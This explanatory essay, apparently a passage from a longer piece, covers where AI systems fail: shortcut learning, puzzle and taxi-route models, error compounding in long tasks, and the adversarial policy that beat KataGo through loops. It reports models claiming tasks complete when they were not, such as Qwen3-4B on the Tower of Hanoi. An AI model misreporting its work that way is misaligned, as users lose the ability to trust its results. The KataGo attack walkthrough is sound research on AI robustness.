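| Evolution | Old, heavily selected skills are the last to be automated | Slow progress on household robots | Early success with speech and faces |
| Unstated skill | Hand-written rules fail, and learning from examples helps | The trouble with early block-stacking robots | Failures of systems that learn from examples |
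| Missing data | Failures shrink as developers collect examples, however old the skill | The car wash question | Models that mention the deciding fact and still answer wrongly |
| Form of the input | Errors depend on tokens or image detail | Finding a letter's position | Counting that doesn't improve with one-letter tokens |

Robots offer the best test of whether evolution or data better explains which tasks are hard for machines, because picking things up is an ancient skill in any setting. The most quoted figure is that robots succeed at only 12% of "real household tasks". Stanford HAI lists it among its highlights, and Margondai and colleagues repeat it. But the figure comes from a simulation, the 2025 BEHAVIOR-1K competition, in which the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 household activities chosen from surveys of what people want robots to do.

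On RLBench, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time. Stanford HAI contrasts predictable labs with unpredictable homes, but RLBench is a simulation too. A more likely reason for the gap is that RLBench has 18 short tasks with 100 demonstrations of each, while the household activities are long and varied. Length alone could explain much of the gap, since 19 independent steps, each with an 89.4% chance of success, would all succeed about 12% of the time.

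Robots can do sustained physical work when the task is narrow. Figure AI's humanoid robot, Figure 02, worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Stanford HAI, though that count doesn't show how often it failed. A production line presents the same few objects again and again, which makes the necessary training examples much easier to collect than in a kitchen. Evolution doesn't explain why factory work should be easier, because both settings require the same old skills of seeing and grasping.

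General-purpose language models can also direct robots to some extent. Stanford HAI describes ResponsibleRobotBench, a set of 23 multi-stage tasks with dangers such as fire and electricity, in which a robot has to notice the hazard, plan around it and ask a person for help when necessary. GPT-4o, an older model, did best of those tested, but it completed only 64% of the tasks safely, which is far from reliable. The result is weak evidence against Moravec, because planning is the kind of reasoning he expected to be easier for machines.

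The evolutionary account has partly predicted the order in which AI abilities have improved. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. According to Stanford HAI, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, rose from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. That year a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But code and mathematics also have many written examples, and a computer can often check the answers, so Narayanan's account and the data explanation predict the same order.

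Robots' progress on household chores could help distinguish these explanations, because companies are now producing the data that the written record lacks. At the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot, people remotely steer about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day, partly to record training examples. If robots trained on such recordings become reliable in unfamiliar kitchens, missing data will have been the main obstacle. If they need far more practice than a person does, that would support Erdil's view that evolution gave the brain a better way to learn.

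## Why does a system that works well fail when conditions change?

Training pushes a system toward rules that fit the training data, but usually many rules fit equally well. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number is double the last, but with 7 if the amount added grows by one each time. Both rules fit the first three numbers, so you can't tell from those numbers which is right. Training a neural network involves the same ambiguity on a far larger scale, and which rule the network learns depends on things like its structure and its random starting weights.

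Underspecification means that the training data and the usual tests do not determine which rule a system learns. Developers usually test a system on examples set aside from the same data, so two rules that agree on the training data will mostly agree on the test too, but they may still disagree once the system is in use. This commonly goes wrong through shortcut learning, in which the system learns a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. For example, it may learn to recommend walking whenever a trip is short.

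In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. X-rays also contain clues to where they were taken, such as the small metal tokens technicians use to mark left and right. A network could therefore use the hospital to help predict the diagnosis, and one trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images.

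The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 at telling patients with pneumonia from those without it on new images from the same two institutions. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUROC was 0.82. When the researchers rebalanced the images so that both original institutions had the same share of pneumonia, the marks no longer predicted the diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant gap in performance between the original institutions and the new one.

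### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails the easiest ones

In the 15 puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on this puzzle, so researchers can see exactly what the training data contained.

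Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a period meaning that the puzzle is solved. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, and each later symbol is the next tile to move, until the period. A conventional algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random starting boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. To solve a new board, the model repeatedly plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

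On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the teacher's solution move for move. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this result, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training data covered about one in ten million of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also lost when it started from a solved board, where the right response is a period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

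Most random boards need at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer. A training set of a million random boards therefore had about a 72% chance of containing none of these easy boards. The test used 3,000 random boards, which had only about a one in a thousand chance of including an easy one, so it was unlikely to reveal failures on them.

The model had seen nearly solved positions within longer solutions, though. Every one of the million solutions passes through them near the end, and the model handles them correctly when it reaches them after a long run of moves. But it had almost never seen one written out as a starting board. In the training data, many moves follow each board description. A rule that says "after the description, start the long solution" fits this data as well as the rule a person would use, which is to stop when the tiles are in order.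 The model may have learned something like the first rule. This is an inference from the data, but it would explain why the model kept moving tiles on a finished board.

People find a board easier the closer it is to finished. This model's performance depended on how often similar starting boards had appeared in training, and the boards people find easiest were the rarest there.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

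A model's mistakes do not always show what it has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on directions between points in Manhattan to see whether they would learn the street map. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a turn-by-turn list of compass directions. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on routes that took random turns.

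On new trips, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning that every turn followed a real street and the route reached its destination. The shortest-path model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors did not explain this, because the researchers got a map much closer to the real one when they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate.

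The researchers also forced the models off course. At each turn, there was a 1% chance that the researchers would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. No streets were closed, though popular accounts describe the test as closing 1% of the city's streets. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 directions, so only about a third of trips would include a forced turn. The fall of 30 percentage points therefore suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route. With a 10% chance per turn, fewer than one route in ten was valid.

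This model was trained on shortest routes, so its training included no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A model that has learned only the usual sequences of turns between places gives the same directions as one that has learned the street map, until the taxi has to leave the usual sequence.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from having recovered the street map, but that conclusion no longer holds for all of them. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model, which produced the tangled map, contains a highly accurate one. From the model's internal activity, they could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to change the taxi's location, the model usually chose the right turn for the new location, so it was using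 the map. For the shortest-path model, the same reading worked for only 12.7% of intersections.

The random-walk model fails because it loses track of where it is. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Normally the pattern for the current intersection is by far the strongest. When that signal weakens, the pattern for another intersection can overtake it, and the model may then make a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns.

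The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such positions made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary trips and 5.4% in the test that produced the tangled map. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

A distribution shift can therefore break a system that learned the wrong rule, or one that learned the right rule but can't apply it reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Both failures produce the same impossible turns, but they need different remedies. The shortest-path model needs different training data to learn the map at all, while the random-walk model needs to track its position more reliably. More layers may help with that. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), taxi models with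 48 narrow layers did substantially better than shallower ones, though the test trips were no longer than the training data had prepared them for.

### Irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

The best-known evidence that language models rely on shortcuts comes from arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math questions, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers then added a statement to each problem that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the added statement is that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

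Accuracy dropped by up to 65%. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, fell from about 95% to 63%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were repeating the steps of similar problems in their training data, where every fact is needed. On such problems, using all the numbers works as well as using only the relevant ones.

The study's finding about changed names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the remaining effect came from difficulty with arithmetic rather than from having memorized the questions.

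Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant sentences, which do seem to mislead models by their meaning and not only by making the problem longer. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), neutral filler of the same length lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points when it contained numbers and had no measurable effect when it didn't. Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by roughly one and a half to two times as much as the filler with numbers.

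A better objection is that many of these clauses are not clearly irrelevant. If a teacher mentions that five kiwis were small, a student might reasonably wonder whether to count them. A March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this objection. The large drop in accuracy reappeared with newly written clauses of the original kind, but it shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, when only clauses that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant were used. Only 117 of 945 clauses passed this check, which may have removed some that were tempting to use but clearly irrelevant. Even so, the result makes it hard to cite the 2024 figures as evidence about newer models.

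The weakness lasted longer in less common languages. On Bangla school problems in *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when the problem included two irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) also tested Bangla problems and found that models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, while one small standard model fell from 54% to 13%. The reasoning models also produced about five times as much text per problem. Neither result covers the strongest models of late 2026.

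### Uneven learning inside a small network

Rare starting boards and missing detours are gaps in the training data. Tsiokos (2026) argues in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* that such gaps only partly explain the failures, and that a network can also learn an intermediate step unevenly or fail to use what it has learned.

Tsiokos built an artificial game to test this. In each round, the network receives a board with four entries, each of which adds a number to one of five slots. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds of what kind of board comes next, and the network has to predict those odds. To do so, it must estimate the slot 1 total well enough to tell high from low and keep track of whether the switch is on, but it doesn't need the other four totals.

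Networks trained only on the prediction encoded the slot-1 total far better than the other totals. A simple classifier reading their internal activity could recover the slot-1 total 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals for the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time, down from 24% to 37% before training. When Tsiokos changed the game so that all five totals mattered, a classifier could recover all five.

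The networks did very well on average, with less than a fortieth of the error of a simple predictor that ignores all earlier boards. But on some specially constructed sequences, their error was as large as the full difference between the odds with the switch on and with it off, so they were predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position. The simple predictor did better in those worst cases.

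In a later round of the experiment, three networks that differed only in their random starting conditions misjudged 58, 328 and 87 boards out of 24,435. Of these 473 mistakes, 433 were on boards whose slot-1 total was close to a dividing line between low, middling and high, although fewer than 4% of all boards are that close. The networks had learned a rule close to the right one and went wrong mostly where a small error in the slot-1 total changes the answer.

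The most useful experiments kept the training data the same and changed one other thing. Some networks had learned to output the totals, but their predictions didn't use that output directly. Letting the predictions use it directly reduced the mistakes from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Networks given the exact totals as a separate input for each possible value made at most two mistakes, compared with between 10 and 317 when the same totals were given as plain numbers. Gaps in the data can't explain these differences. The first result resembles the way chatbots mention the fact that should decide the car wash question and then answer wrongly, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

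Tsiokos has an interest in the outcome, declared in the paper. Six Birds Theory, Tsiokos's general account of how one level of description builds on another, motivated both the game and the hypothesis. The measurements don't depend on the theory, and Tsiokos fixed the criteria for success before each round of experiments, which left less room to interpret the results favorably. The study's small scale is a bigger reason for caution. The networks have about 40,000 parameters and were tested on one invented task, with only three runs per condition, and results often differed severalfold between runs. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences for which the predictions were badly off, and 19 remain unexplained. The study shows that a network can hold information without using it reliably, but not how often this causes failures in large language models.

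### How far varied training data helps

The taxi experiments are also good evidence that varied training data makes a system more robust. With a 1% chance of a forced random turn at each step, 99% of the routes from the model trained on random walks were valid. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, 74% were still valid. A random walk often heads away from its destination, so the training data included examples of continuing from awkward places.

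This model also had a much larger network than the shortest-path model and much more data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million, but neither seems to be the main reason for its advantage. The model trained on slightly altered shortest routes had an equally large network and 31 million routes, yet a 1% chance of a forced turn cut its valid routes to 52%. More examples of nearly the same kind of driving did not help it recover from a wrong turn.

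Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly. Championship games are a narrow sample of the game, since experts avoid most of the positions that bad moves lead to.

Image classifiers show the benefit on a larger scale. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet itself both got 76% right. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP got 60% right and the older network 25%. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, the figures were 72% and 33%. But CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than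 a simple statistical method, because its training set contained almost no pictures like them.

Recent language models cope well with many changes in presentation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, including substituted words, distorted text and unusual layouts. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open-weight models lost about half. All the models handled substituted words fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% despite being a strong model otherwise, so general ability does not guarantee that a model can handle these changes. The results do not isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in many other ways.

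More data from the same range helps much less outside that range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with small networks that learn to compute x² from examples. The networks can only join straight lines, so they approximate the curve with short segments. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 reduced the error within the training range about eightfold, mostly because the segments met at better points. Beyond the last example, such a network extends its final segment. If the examples stop at x = 3, even a line with exactly the right slope there gives 51 for x = 10, instead of the correct 100.

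Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it computes the same rule that produced the data. This is too strict as a practical guide, because an approximate rule can stay useful for some distance outside the training range, as the straight line does at x = 3.1. Having the right rule somewhere in the network also isn't enough, as the random-walk taxi model shows.

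Varied training data mainly prepares a system for changes that resemble differences already in the data, such as a new accent, another hospital's scanner, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar room. It helps against a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the answer. Another million X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have broken that link for the pneumonia network. Varied data can't help when the right answer changes after training, as it does after an election. It also helps little with rare combinations of ordinary things, such as a car wash within walking distance or a puzzle that starts out solved. Developers can add examples of these once someone notices the gap, but an opponent may find other gaps first, as amateurs did against Go programs stronger than any professional.

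## Does performance decline gradually or collapse?

Performance can decline gradually or collapse, and the two are easy to confuse. A long task can take a system outside its competence even when every step is familiar, because small error rates compound. Performance then declines steadily, though a graph can make the decline look sudden. Some systems also fail abruptly, at a point that can't be predicted from their results on shorter tasks.

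### How small errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the result. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at 99.9% per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the longest task a system can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes it about ten times longer.

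In one experiment, models received a list that paired words with numbers. Each turn gave one word from the list, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

These models answered without writing out any reasoning, and their errors were not independent, because they made more mistakes after the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason in writing before they answer. When asked to add up many numbers in one go, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean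 about one error in 10,000 steps.

The error rate can also depend on how many steps the user asks for. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompts for longer tasks.

### What changes when a system catches its errors

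A system can fix an error it detects by repeating the step, but an undetected error can spoil every later step that depends on it. Suppose the system that is 99% reliable has a checker that catches nine errors out of ten and makes it redo those steps. Only about one step in 1,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, so the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. In exchange, the system has to run the checks and repeat about one step in a hundred. Even if the checker could only stop the task, the user would know not to rely on the result.

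One way to catch errors is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

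Meyerson and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a separate request for each move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Suppose a model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the leading answer is right with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a two-vote lead cuts the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. With this voting at every step, a 100-step task succeeds about 99% of the time.

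The calculation assumes that separate tries fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted or unusually long answers to make shared mistakes less likely. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Without such checks, a model may make an error and continue without acknowledging it. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, then another 40, and reported that all the disks had reached the target peg. It had listed only 63 moves, but moving seven disks takes at least 127.

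Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found similar behavior in 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models on tasks such as tracking account balances. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered from it. Individual steps after the error didn't look unusual, and someone who checked only the final result would discover the failure too late to correct it easily.

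### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence of collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025.

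Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to near zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability beyond a certain level of complexity.

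Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of Apple's experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a solution to the 13-disk tower takes about 82,000 tokens, but Apple allowed only 64,000. When someone else reran the test, a model stopped listing moves and wrote that it was keeping the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which is impossible. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk tower instead of a list of moves, several models wrote one that worked, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

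The River Crossing objection is correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the unsolvable puzzles, along with towers of more than 12 disks. Limits on output length explain much less of the failure. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, far short of any limit. A model that had only stopped early would have left an incomplete list of correct moves. Writing a program that solves the puzzle shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

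Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position just reached, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues got much further by supplying the strategy, asking for one move at a time and choosing each move by vote. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

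Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models a simple rule for choosing each Tower of Hanoi move and asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk solution. As they asked for more moves, accuracy collapsed in the same way. Since the rule left almost nothing to work out, they attributed the collapse to small errors adding up rather than a failure of reasoning. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models, but the result agrees with Apple's own finding that supplying the algorithm did not help.

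The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure, even when given the instructions. This finding holds up, but it does not show that they couldn't reason. The drop in the amount of reasoning also holds up, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar in their shorter requests, but its cause remains unclear.

### How scoring turns a slope into a cliff

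Apple counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single wrong move, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a collapse. The table shows a hypothetical system that gets 99.5% of its moves right whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
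| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A graph of the last column would show the system handling six disks but failing with ten, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

This can't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire 10-disk solution, so at a constant error rate the first mistake should come equally late in both. Zhao found that longer tasks lower accuracy on the same opening steps, which could explain the difference.

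How steeply performance appears to decline depends partly on how answers are scored. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce chains of linked facts. When a chain counted only if every link was right, GPT-5's score fell by 36.6 percentage points between one-link and three-link chains. When the same answers were rescored with partial credit for each correct link, the drop was 12.8 points.

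The same effect can make progress look sudden. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models get larger, but in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this may result from all-or-nothing measures. The jumps they examined became smooth curves under measures that count partial improvement, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Others dispute how much this explains. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which a tipping point remained even under continuous measures.

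Partial credit can also overstate a model's performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. All-or-nothing scoring better measures whether a user gets a usable sum, though partial credit is better for detecting changes in the system's underlying accuracy.

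### Telling a gradual decline from an abrupt one

If errors are independent, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% and 99% becomes about 98%. A much steeper fall means the steps have become less reliable or the system has reached some other limit.

By this test, the decline that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found in algebra problems is abrupt. All seven models scored 100% on problems with up to 12 branches, then dropped sharply between 15 and 25. A model with 8 billion parameters failed at the same problem sizes as one with 235 billion. Independent errors can't explain this, because a system that is 99% reliable at 12 branches would still be about 98% reliable at 24.

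Some of Mittal's results also show a sharper decline than a steady rate of loss would produce. In one task, a model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At a steady rate of loss, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links (87% squared), but it succeeded only 13% of the time. A steady rate still fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, performance held level and then dropped sharply.

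Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation for such plateaus. They tested eight kinds of repetitive task, including addition and list reversal, and found that the pⁿ formula fitted badly. They propose that a model gives slight weight to irrelevant parts of its input, and that the resulting errors build up as the task gets longer but change the model's output only when their total is large enough. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r is the level of noise. The table compares this with independent errors, using values that make the two equal at length 100.

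| Length of task | Independent errors | Errors that build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

A developer who tested both systems only at length 25 would choose the second, without any warning that it does worse at length 200. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit once the researchers made the model follow a single method.

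Among models current in early 2026, performance declined more gradually on average as tasks got longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models completed 76.3% of short tasks and 52.1% of very long ones. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed at least 79.8% of the longest tasks, while the weaker Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5% to 12.1% at medium length. Even with partial credit, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software engineering, but by only 0.03 on extracting information from documents. This is probably because a mistake in one part of a program can break the rest, while a misread entry in a document usually leaves the others intact.

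One model can also decline gradually on a task where another collapses. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect even on the largest logic problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined fairly gently. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40%. The stronger models may also collapse on problems larger than those tested.

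Average performance can decline smoothly even when performance on individual tasks collapses suddenly. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, then concluded in 2026 that it falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that we can't determine which is right from the curve of success against task length. If tasks vary in difficulty, the hard ones produce most of the failures at short lengths, and the remaining easy ones flatten the curve, even if the risk within every task is constant or rising.

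This may also be why Lohn found that image classifiers lose accuracy gradually as pictures become less like their training data. Each picture could have its own breaking point, and averaging thousands of them would give a smooth curve. The algebra problems, which were built to a common pattern, reached their breaking points at nearly the same size. A gradual average decline therefore helps predict how many tasks will fail, but it doesn't show that performance on any particular task will decline gradually.

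## How did an amateur beat Go programs stronger than any professional?

The amateur, Kellin Pelrine, copied a method from an AI program that he and other researchers had trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The method works because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo can estimate its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game and then lose because such a group is captured.

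### Capture and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A loop forms when one player's stones join into a ring around an enemy group. Suppose a black ring encloses some white stones, and White then surrounds the ring from outside. Black can usually save the ring by capturing the white stones inside, which have few liberties and cannot escape. If Black waits too long, White fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it.

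### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, David Wu's Go program released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search tries promising moves and likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" measures how much searching KataGo does before each move.

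KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities matched the search results and its win estimates matched the game results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo plays better than any person with more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating implies that it would win about 98% of games against the top human player.

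### An opponent trained against KataGo

Wang and colleagues built their attacker from the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but trained it against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Without search, KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to use loops.

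The loop attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet it is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It ranked at about a novice's level on the online server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games against the public.

Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a customized KataGo. Pelrine even beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose. The method also worked against Leela Zero, another strong program. Pelrine is an expert-level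 amateur, so these results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

### One game, move by move

The project's *Game analysis* describes a typical game in which the attacker played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

1. **Move 9.** White has opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player in Black's position would also have a large advantage.
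2. **Move 20.** White begins building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that White can't save it if Black tries to capture it.
3. **Move 74.** White starts using these stones to help surround Black. Over more than 100 moves, White encircles the black stones in the top left and leads KataGo into joining them in a ring.
4. **Move 189.** Until now, Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that did so. KataGo has played elsewhere, and White's move makes the capture unavoidable.
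5. **Move 298.** The game ends with White ahead by 83.5 points.

In another game, KataGo had 4,096 visits and its estimate swung back and forth before the attacker captured the ring at move 273.

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

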